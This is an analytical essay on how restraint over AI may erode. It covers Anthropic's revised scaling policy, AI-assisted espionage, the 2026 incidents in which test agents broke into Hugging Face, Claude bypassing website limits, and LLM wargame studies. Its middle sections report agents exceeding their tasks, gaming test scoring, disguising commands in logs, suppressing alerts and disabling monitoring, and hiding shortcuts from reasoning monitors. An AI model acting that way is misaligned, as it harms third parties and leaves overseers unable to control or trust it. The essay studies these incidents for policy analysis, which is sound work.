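The body of Anthropic's 2025 policy was much firmer than its footnote. If a model in training became as capable as one that already needed stronger security, Anthropic promised to "pause training" until that security was in place. If even temporary measures could not adequately protect a finished model, Anthropic would withdraw or delete it.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a new policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists what the company will do regardless of what its competitors do, which includes keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. It separately lists what the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risks low. Anthropic wrote of these stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

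Anthropic's main argument was that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also cited the ambiguity of its tests and a political climate hostile to regulation. It added that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, citing as an example a RAND report that described security against the most capable governments as "currently not possible".

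Williams and Freund mention another reason. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to announce that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could lead to very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

An executive made the argument about competitors more bluntly, telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. But Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused and others raced ahead. No particular breach by a rival prompted the change. Germany's return to unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917 similarly followed a forecast rather than a new incident at sea.

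Williams and Freund were at first fairly negative about the new policy. They thought that without the pause commitment, Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. They also argued that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation.

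They became more positive after studying the policy, partly because Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard. It also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and preferred an honest statement to a promise it would not keep. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also credited the company for its honesty but concluded that it was basically giving up on hard commitments.

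The change therefore affected expectations more than conduct. People who had thought the old policy was binding could no longer count on a pause, but the protections on Anthropic's models were the same immediately before and after the change. Whether this counts as an erosion of restraint depends on what Anthropic and its rivals do when the stricter measures become burdensome.

Anthropic has since softened the impression that it would never pause alone. It clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and the July 2026 version adds that it would "strongly consider pausing" even in situations its formal commitments do not cover (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*). Anthropic would still decide at the time, so a rival can't rely on a pause in advance.

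### Waiting for others to go first

In the new policy, Anthropic also promises to do more under certain conditions. If it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model (roughly, one that can greatly speed up AI research), it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary. If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay to do so.

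Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if others did not keep up. Now it begins with weaker future commitments and strengthens them if others strengthen theirs or if it is well ahead.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the starting point matters. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate from the first round. If both begin by defecting and then copy each other, they defect forever, though each would cooperate if the other did so first. Anthropic's case is less extreme because it keeps a minimum level of protection whatever its rivals do. But if every company adopted Anthropic's rule for the strictest safeguards, none would have a reason to go first unless it had a clear lead.

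The word "all" makes the second promise harder to trigger. Suppose Anthropic has four relevant competitors, and each independently has an 80% chance of demonstrating strong safety measures. The chance that all four do is 41% (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). A single company can block the condition by refusing or by keeping its safeguards secret.

### Do such clauses deter anyone?

A threat deters only if carrying it out would hurt the side that breaks the rule. If Germany had attacked Britain with gas, Britain would have used gas on Germany. But if OpenAI weakened its safeguards because a rival had done so, most of the added danger would fall on the public. The rival would lose at most some of the commercial advantage it had gained by weakening its own safeguards.

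That loss might matter to a company that hoped to win customers by releasing a product early, but it would not matter to one that thought the safeguards were pointless or could not afford them. Anthropic's old promise to press for regulation was closer to a deterrent, since a law could bind the rival that had caused the problem. Otherwise, the clauses mostly let one company's defection spread to others. They may still be useful, because a company may be more willing to make a strong promise if it has a way out.

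OpenAI's requirement to stay above its rival should at least limit how far safeguards fall. If safeguards had a score and one company dropped from 100 to 60, a competitor with OpenAI's clause could drop to, say, 66. The first company would then have no grounds for going lower, because its competitor would still be safer, so the decline would stop.

Safeguards can keep weakening if companies misjudge each other. Suppose two companies start with safeguards scored at 100, but each underestimates the other's by 20% and sets its own 10% above that estimate. The first company estimates the second's score at 80 and lowers its own to 88. The second then estimates the first's at about 70 and lowers its own to 77. After five moves the latest score is 53, and each company believes its safeguards are still stronger than the other's. The numbers are invented, and the words "rigorously confirm" are meant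 to prevent such errors, but a company cannot easily inspect a competitor's monitoring or security.

The argument that one more unsafe system adds little risk is weaker for accidents than for misuse. Criminals who can already use one unprotected model may gain little from a second. But if each of two unsafe systems independently had a 5% chance of causing a disaster in a year, the chance of at least one disaster would be 9.75%, nearly twice the risk from one system. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would forbid the second system if the company applied it strictly. In its footnote, Anthropic assumed that its own share of the risk would be small.

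### An espionage campaign run with Claude

While companies worked on limits, attackers were already using their models. Csernatoni and Pawlak write that groups linked to China used Claude against foreign governments and critical infrastructure in 2025, and call this the first publicly reported large-scale operation of its kind. Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign that November. It said the hackers had targeted about 30 organizations and broken into a few, and that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people making a handful of important decisions.

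The campaign broke Anthropic's rules for its customers, but it did not clearly break a norm between states, because the UN norms do not ban espionage and the infrastructure norm concerns damage. In the wartime cases, governments held back their own weapons. Here, a company tried to restrict a tool, and a foreign state allegedly used it anyway. Even if other AI companies kept all their promises, they might not prevent the next such attack.

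Anthropic could at least see what the attackers were doing, because they were using its service. The company that runs a model may therefore have better evidence of who was responsible for an attack than the victim does. It loses this advantage when attackers run a freely available model on their own computers or hide behind someone else's account.

### American companies in offensive operations

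The United States has responded to cybercrime partly by allowing some companies to attack criminal groups. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the government promised to "unleash the private sector", according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, and on August 12 President Trump ordered a program to do so. Under the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), approved American companies may secretly enter foreign criminal groups' computers to collect information, and may also disrupt or destroy the groups' systems.

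The companies act on behalf of the government and under its supervision. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must review each operation, and a company needs written approval before it begins. The directors may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force under international law. The government can require a company to put up at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* says the order reflects a more aggressive American posture but lacks details that will decide whether the program works.

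The published order does not mention AI, but others soon connected it to AI. In *AI-Cyber Operations*, Bearman (2026) argues that the United States needs safeguards from both government and industry to lead in this field. In *Fighting AI with AI*, Baldoni (2026) thinks companies will have to operate defensive AI agents themselves, because attacks can spread faster than governments can react. Baldoni would let companies take narrow, reversible steps on their own systems, such as suspending an agent or cutting off its access, within limits governments set in advance. Companies would still need government permission to enter another country's networks.

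Written approval is a clearer rule than most that AI companies have adopted, but it applies to an operation as a whole. If a company used an agent, a director would approve the plan without seeing each decision the agent made while carrying it out. A company that discovers an operation has gone beyond its limits must stop and report it. The order's examples of such errors all involve American people or computers, although a mistake in a foreign hospital or ministry would be more likely to provoke another government.

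The program also has a weakness in how it identifies targets. Officials are to assume that a foreign group is neither part of a government nor wholly under its direction unless they have clear intelligence otherwise. But many hackers work for a state some of the time and for themselves the rest. An American company could therefore attack a group that the US government considers criminal but another government considers its own. That government would have good reason to treat the attack as an act of the United States.

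## What AI agents have done, in real accidents and in simulated crises

In 2026, AI agents broke several of these limits without instructions from the companies running them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each described at least one accident in testing or training their models. Researchers have also put *language models*, the systems such agents run on, in charge of imaginary countries to see how they respond to a provocation. The accidents and the simulations are evidence about different questions, because nobody was provoking the agents in the accidents and nobody could get hurt in the simulations.

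### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. To prove that it has succeeded, an agent must retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than its products have, to learn what the models were capable of.

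The agents got onto the internet and communicated with one another, which OpenAI had meant to prevent, and attacked another company, which nothing in their tasks allowed. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI systems. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of what individual agents wrote and did. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

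The attackers acted deliberately, but the break-in was still an accident, like the sinking of the *Athenia*, because nobody in charge had intended it. Some agents wrote that the attack went beyond their task but carried on. One paused because its instructions did not cover harming a real company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first treated as authorization. Others refused to take part, and a few took steps to stop the transfer of private data.

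Much of the trouble came from tasks the agents could not solve. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. Some were impossible because of mistakes in the test. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags anyway, but they expected the scoring program to check how they got them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI emphasizes that they were looking for solutions. Either way, they gained nothing, because OpenAI's scoring program did not check how the flags were produced.

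OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Security staff rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages, but the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI resumed the tests, and by July 8 the agents had a new board.

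Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly identified the intruder as a system of autonomous agents, and suggested that they were using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely available model without restrictions. Neither guess pointed to a test at a leading AI company. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own network on July 19, about eight days after the main attack began. Its investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI announced its role on July 21. Germany, by comparison, took almost four weeks to learn the truth about the *Athenia*.

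### Responses from the victim, other companies and governments

Hugging Face did not strike back. It repaired its systems and reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew the source. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, later thanked OpenAI for its help, and OpenAI brought the company into its trusted access program, according to Cyber Daily. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Delangue also asked for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defenses, and for details of the hack that others in the industry could study.

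When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze the attack with other companies' commercial AI models, the models' safeguards, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked the requests. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a freely available model that they could run on their own computers. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safeguards, but it advised other defenders to have such a model ready. If many defenders do, stricter limits at the leading companies will send some customers to models whose makers cannot see or restrict how they are used.

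Fortune (2026) reported that within days, AI industry executives were pressing OpenAI for details. Anthropic searched its own records and disclosed on July 30 that Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems in three incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a fourth, from January, which the first search of about 141,000 records had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

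In these accidents, unlike OpenAI's, the people who set up the tests made the initial mistake. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic later added a program that detects when a model aggressively tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets online. The program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

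Anthropic published its own failures nine days after OpenAI announced its accident, rather than using the accident to advertise its own safety or as an excuse to relax. This suggests that OpenAI's accident made Anthropic look harder for the same problem. Anthropic also had a selfish reason to publish its failures, since customers and regulators would probably judge a hidden break-in more harshly than an admitted one.

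A coalition of US state attorneys general was less forgiving than Hugging Face and demanded more openness from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, but the model that drove the attack was for internal research only. The difference matters because most company limits concern what customers can use, and this accident happened before any release.

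California sued OpenAI on November 16, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua 2026) reports the complaint's most serious factual claim, that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has tested this claim yet.

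California wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the disputed practices. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If each of the roughly 53 undisclosed incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total about $265,000. A court could count violations very differently, but the orders are probably a bigger threat to OpenAI than the penalties. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson who objected that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

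The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission may open formal investigations in December or January and could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. The Commission has said only that it is assessing the replies. Its legal position is uncertain because the EU's AI Act exempts research and both companies' accidents happened during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers were already disputing how far the law reaches.

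### What OpenAI changed

After the break-in, OpenAI paused *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI also built more isolated test environments and tightened internet access.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of agents' written reasoning in every test and reinforcement learning run that involves tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July test. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI had such monitors before July but did not run them on the July test. It later ran its current system on the test's records and found that the system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging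 Face.

These findings come from OpenAI alone, because METR's investigation did not cover the planned repairs. METR had unusually good access, but OpenAI could remove confidential information from METR's report. METR also relied on often unreliable AI agents to read much of the material. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine whether a developer's repairs address the root causes of an incident, which could take weeks or months.

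There is already some evidence that the repairs were incomplete. According to California's complaint, as Boone describes it, OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

OpenAI's pause bears on Anthropic's argument that a company that stops alone will simply fall behind. OpenAI stopped part of its training without waiting for anyone else, and accepted what it called significant costs and delays. But it was mostly protecting itself. By July 19 its agents had taken full control of one of its research clusters, so continuing would have been dangerous whatever its competitors did. The pause is therefore weak evidence that a company would stop because of a risk mainly to other people.

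### Claude on real websites

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed a milder set of accidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal use, Claude ran commands on somebody else's server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and accessed data that its owner had restricted or charged for. It also got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to U.S. federal, state or local government agencies.

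Anthropic judged the effects to be minimal and the behavior much less serious than the earlier break-ins. It did not name the organizations, partly at their request, so outsiders cannot check this assessment. It notified each agency involved and briefed the White House.

Anthropic also stopped giving models live web access in its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). That prevents a repeat but makes the tests less like the work customers give Claude, so Anthropic may learn about some problems later.

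IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the disclosure prompted a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems. Anthropic mentions only the briefing, so it is uncertain whether the disclosure led to the directive. None of the agencies is known to have retaliated. An American company had reported the problem to them itself, which made this about the easiest kind of breach to treat as an accident.

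### Google's accidental penalty

Google's accident happened during a training run and did not involve breaking into anyone's systems. Developers watch for misconduct partly by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works, which helps only if the model writes down what it is actually doing. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from several competing AI companies, urged developers to consider how their training choices affect this monitoring. If a developer punishes a model for writing about misconduct, the model may learn to continue the misconduct without mentioning it in its reasoning.

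*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, which alone would have made the training look successful, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Google defended the norm by citing the accident as an example of why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning. There was no victim to demand anything, and competitors could not have detected the error if Google had kept quiet. They would have the same difficulty detecting such penalties if another company decided to accept them because they made its models look better behaved.

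OpenAI could reconstruct the attack in the Hugging Face case, and says it could have caught the agents in time, largely because they had written out their plans in plain words. METR found that about 7% of the records it evaluated contained false entries, all of them small, because some agents had learned to disguise which commands they ran. Monitoring will become much less useful if future agents both falsify their records and keep their intentions out of their reasoning.

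### Tighter limits, at least for now

Nobody is known to have retaliated for any of these accidents with an attack. No company has publicly cited them as a reason to lower its safeguards, although OpenAI's conditional commitment shows that companies have thought about when a rival's conduct would justify lowering safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their testing rules, and Google reaffirmed an existing one.

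The companies' language also suggests that the norm survived. OpenAI wrote that the incident should never have occurred, and did not claim that its agents were entitled to search other companies' systems. The spokesperson's reply to California came closer to an excuse, because describing the problem as one that every lab has could make it seem normal. But the spokesperson objected to singling out one company and did not dispute the rule.

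The accidents, though, are a weak test of whether retaliation erodes these limits. Hugging Face could not lawfully retaliate and had good commercial reasons to get along with OpenAI. Competitors lost nothing in the break-in. The most forceful responses came from governments with power over the companies, and a lawsuit is not a reprisal between equals.

It is also too early to judge, because new caution may not last, as Germany's did not after the *Lusitania*. OpenAI's new rules were about three months old in early December, and the pressure to drop them will be greatest when they delay an important product. If California is right about the number of incidents, most of them are also missing from the public record. Fewer announcements could mean that the companies have become safer or that they are disclosing less.

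### Language models in charge of countries

The best-known early simulation is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues. In each run, one language model controlled eight imaginary countries, each with its own history and aims. On each of 14 simulated days, the model chose every country's actions from a list of 27, which ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict.

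All five models escalated in some runs, often in sudden jumps that were hard to predict. They tended to build up their armed forces even when they could have disarmed, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm made the most aggressive choices.

Escalation did not require provocation. In the scenario with no initial conflict, the average escalation score of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, rose from about 10 to about 26. Retaliation may have contributed once the first country had acted, but the study does not show that these models stayed peaceful until provoked.

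Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, added two simple interventions to an existing wargame experiment. The interventions required no technical skill and substantially reduced escalation throughout the game. A model's aggression in such an experiment therefore depends partly on how the researchers set it up. A careful user could probably reduce it, and a careless or hostile user could presumably increase it.

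In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, matched newer models against each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

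At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to comply.

Payne's simulation also included accidents, in which the game carried out a harsher action than the model had chosen. These occurred in 86% of the games. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars resulted from accidents that raised GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to the maximum. Gemini chose the third deliberately.

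These games are weak evidence that accidents cause escalation between AI systems. If 18 of the 21 games had an accident and 20 had nuclear use, then only three games had no accident, and at least two of those also went nuclear. The models would probably have used nuclear weapons even without the accidents. The two accidental wars show only that an error does more damage when a player has already gone close to the limit.

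Claude won eight of its 12 games against other models, GPT-5.2 won six and Gemini won four. That ranking may not mean much, because a player with even chances would win at least eight of 12 games about 19% of the time. Deadlines had a more striking effect on GPT-5.2. It was cautious in open-ended games and won none of them, but it became much more aggressive when given a deadline and won three-quarters of those games.

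Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 400 foreign policy scenarios in the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*. The models often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. Two rivals who consulted the same model could therefore get different advice about the same incident.

### Compared with human players

People in wargames sometimes escalate too, so a high rate of nuclear use does not by itself show that models are worse than people. Payne's study had no human players for comparison. The most direct comparison is in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), in which Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had 214 national security experts work in teams through an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. They then gave the same crisis to language models from OpenAI.

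The models and the experts broadly agreed but differed significantly on particular actions. The level of violence varied with the model and with whether it chose directly or first wrote out a discussion among imaginary advisers. Those discussions were unrealistically harmonious, and the models played much the same way whether the researchers described the advisers as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

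That last result is a problem for anyone using models to predict a human crisis, because a simulation in which everyone agrees leaves out the arguments that sometimes stop a government from retaliating. Göring wanted revenge in May 1940, and some of Kennedy's advisers favored an attack in October 1962, but they did not get their way.

### Forgiving a single defection

Repeated games allow a cleaner test, because researchers can insert exactly one defection and watch what follows. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (first released in 2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that defected once and then always cooperated. After that one defection, GPT-4 defected in every remaining round.

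This is harsher than tit-for-tat, which would have returned to cooperation a round later. Two players like this, each making a mistake in 1% of rounds, would probably stop cooperating for good within 35 rounds. However, GPT-4 became more forgiving when the researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes. Without that explanation, it seems to have treated the defection as a sign of what the opponent was like.

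Other models behaved differently. In *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), Fontana, Pierri and Aiello had three models play 100-round games against opponents that defected at random. GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 cooperated more than people typically do and rarely retaliated as long as the opponent defected less than 30% of the time. Llama 2's successor, Llama 3, was uncooperative and exploited its opponent unless the opponent always cooperated. So a model's behavior can reverse from one version to the next.

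Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments that mixed models from three companies with traditional strategies such as tit-for-tat. They varied how likely each match was to end after each round. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even against hostile opponents, which badly hurt their scores. Anthropic's Claude was the most willing to restore cooperation after either it or its opponent had defected.

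GPT-4 had been unforgiving two years earlier, so knowing that a model comes from OpenAI doesn't predict how it will behave. A model's behavior in one game is also a poor guide to its behavior in another. Claude was the most forgiving player in these tournaments, but a different version of Claude offered no concessions in Payne's simulated nuclear crises. Players in those crises had much more to lose by trusting their opponent, and far more ways to respond.

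### What the simulations leave out

All of these results depend on which actions were available. A player in the prisoner's dilemma cannot ask whether a defection was a mistake, whereas real governments have often asked or waited for more information. A simulation that offers many kinds of attack and rewards victory may also lead a model to infer that the researchers want it to fight. However, Payne's models had ways to back down and did not use them.

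Small changes to the instructions and software around a model can have very large effects on its behavior. OpenAI retested how often a model tried to compromise its infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could drop more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. If a crisis simulation is equally sensitive, its escalation rates are weak evidence of how a government's system would behave with different instructions, approval rules and monitoring.

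Models also have nothing to lose in a game, and may well treat it as fiction. This is usually a reason to discount the results, since a model might be more careful if it had evidence that real people would die. But in Anthropic's four break-ins, Claude attacked real organizations after its instructions had told it that everything was simulated. Human players know when they are no longer in a game, but an agent could mistake a real situation for a simulation and act as it would in a game.

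The models also change faster than researchers can study them. By May 2025, when *Nature Human Behaviour* published the finding about GPT-4's unforgiving play, OpenAI had already removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT.

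## The argument from the historical cases to AI, premise by premise

City bombing and submarine warfare suggest one way in which restraint over AI could fail. Laid out step by step, the argument has five premises:

1. Informal limits now restrain rival governments and companies in how they use AI.
2. AI agents will break these limits by accident, in ways that look intended.
3. Rivals will answer in kind.
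4. Each answer moves the line that both sides accept, and the line does not move back.
5. Nothing in place stops this.

If all five premises are true, the limits will wear away even though nobody wants them to. The premises can be true of governments, which mainly limit how they attack each other, but false of companies, which mainly limit how they test and release their models.

### Do informal limits restrain AI rivals?

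The best support for this premise is that the United States and China have apparently not shut down each other's power or water, even though AI has made attacks cheaper. No court enforces this restraint, but written limits often lack enforcement too. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight, not even a procedure for raising concerns.

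Some of this may not be restraint, however. A government reveals its hidden access to a rival's network by using it, so both governments may be saving their access for a war. Companies test their models partly because they lose customers when a model misbehaves. If each side is only following its own interests, there is no understanding between them for an accident to damage.

Self-interest does not explain everything. OpenAI would not need its conditional commitment if its safeguards had no drawbacks for the company. A government could use a few of its less valuable footholds in a dispute without spoiling its war plans, and fear of retaliation probably helps explain why it does not. The premise is probably true of attacks on power and water, and partly true of company safeguards. It is weakest for nuclear launches, which leaders would want to keep under human control anyway.

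### Will agents break the limits in ways that look intended?

The accidents of 2026 leave little doubt that agents will break limits without anyone ordering them to. Better safety methods may not come in time to prevent this. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

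The premise that such accidents will look intended is less certain. In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), the defense analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre imagine an autonomous system firing on another country's forces. The victim could not tell whether the other side's leaders meant the attack as a signal. Even a system that follows its programming perfectly may do something its commander would have forbidden had they foreseen the situation.

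Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that human soldiers create the same uncertainty, but soldiers can interpret an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". No AI system could do that in 2021. Leading models now can, but they may not obey an order they understand. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face carried on after writing that they were going beyond their task.

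Agents can also make the same mistake many times at once. When Lemp misjudged the *Athenia*, no other German submarine torpedoed a liner that evening. Copies of one model share its flaws, so one badly worded instruction could send hundreds of agents into forbidden networks in a single night. The victim would have good reason to think the intrusions were a planned campaign.

A mistake can also look deliberate when the weapon works as intended. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a Tomahawk missile destroyed an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead, more than 110 of them children. Wan and colleagues cite a Military Times investigation that found old data was a likely cause. An AI system the Pentagon uses to select targets still listed the school as a military site. People in Minab could see only that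 a precise weapon had hit a school.

However, AI agents usually leave better records than pilots or submarine captains do, as OpenAI's did in July. An owner can use such records to show that nobody ordered the attack.

But the records belong to the owner, and a rival government would have to trust that they were complete and genuine. Hugging Face could cooperate with OpenAI and complain to the police, which a foreign ministry under attack usually cannot do. The ministry may not even know whose agent to ask about. In November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools had apparently helped someone attack Britain's work and pensions ministry. Investigators were still looking into the incident. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) lists the loss of confident attribution among four ways AI could make deterrence fail. So the premise is plausible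 between hostile governments, but the known accidents do not yet confirm it.

### Will rivals answer in kind?

Governments and companies answer a rival in kind for different reasons. A government that retaliates wants to hurt the rival enough to change its behavior. A company that lowers its safeguards because a competitor has done so usually wants to keep up (*competitive matching*). Retaliation requires a culprit and some belief about what the culprit intended, while matching requires only the belief that a competitor is getting ahead.

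Governments have sometimes retaliated quickly for acts that the other side had not ordered, as Britain did against Berlin in 1940. But they have answered most known cyberattacks mildly or not at all, and using machines may make them more patient. *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024) describes how a Russian fighter dumped fuel and flew in front of an American drone over the Black Sea in March 2023, then struck it, and the drone was lost. The fighter's conduct would have broken the Incidents at Sea agreement if the drone had carried a crew. The United States protested but did not retaliate. Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, argues that losing a machine stirs less emotion than losing people, which lets governments back down.

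That argument applies when the victim loses a machine, but not when a machine kills the victim's citizens. The premise also does not require governments to retaliate often. Suppose agents caused 30 serious accidents between rivals in a year, and each had a 3% chance of provoking retaliation. The chance of at least one reprisal would be about 60% (1 − 0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.60). These figures are invented, but they show how a government could choose not to retaliate for nearly every accident and still end up in an exchange of attacks.

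Retaliation can also fail to achieve its purpose. Generous and colleagues point out that it might be impossible to deter or threaten a powerful AI system that had escaped human control. A reprisal could still push the owner to supervise its agents better, but if nobody could control the agent any longer, the reprisal would only add to the harm.

A company has little reason to drop most safeguards in reprisal, because dropping them does not hurt its competitor. Suppose a company skips a month of testing and its agent then damages a customer's network. A competitor might skip its own tests to release its product at the same time, but it would be responding to the first company's head start. It would have the same reason to skip them if the first company's agent had worked perfectly.

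An accident should make companies less willing to match a competitor's lower standards, because it shows the harm that skipping tests can cause. After the accidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their rules. Company safeguards are probably in more danger when a competitor cuts corners without any visible trouble. If it wins customers that way for a year, the others will find their own tests harder to justify.

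Competition can therefore wear down these limits without any accident. Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argues that countries are not in an AI arms race by the usual definition, since military AI made up only about 0.7% of the American defense budget in 2020. It still warns of a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which each military shortens its testing because it fears others will deploy first. That fear can come true even if no one cheats, because each side's hurry confirms the other's suspicion.

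This kind of pressure can arise without a rival. The V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane, crashed four times during development, killing 30 people. Its makers had planned 103 tests of a dangerous airflow condition but carried out only 33. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 of the 30. The program's manager blamed a funding deadline.

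Scharre also notes that armed forces have strong reasons to want equipment that works, and the same is true of companies and their customers. But this incentive mainly prevents failures that the owner notices. An agent that completes its task by trespassing on someone else's network appears to its owner to have worked. The incentive may therefore do little to prevent harm to third parties, which is the harm most likely to anger rivals.

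### Does the line move only one way?

British bombing orders from 1940 to 1942 are good evidence for this premise, because none of them restored an earlier limit. One reason is that each side sees its latest step as a response to the other, so it waits for the other to step back first. Another is that crews train for the new method, planners rely on it, and going back comes to look like a concession.

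Conflicts between smaller countries may also move the line. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue that regional and civil wars set precedents for great powers. Where rules are weak or absent, armies can spread AI-generated disinformation, pass armed drones to militias, or try out weapons that choose their own targets. Once these practices are normal in a small war, a great power can adopt them without breaking any expectation.

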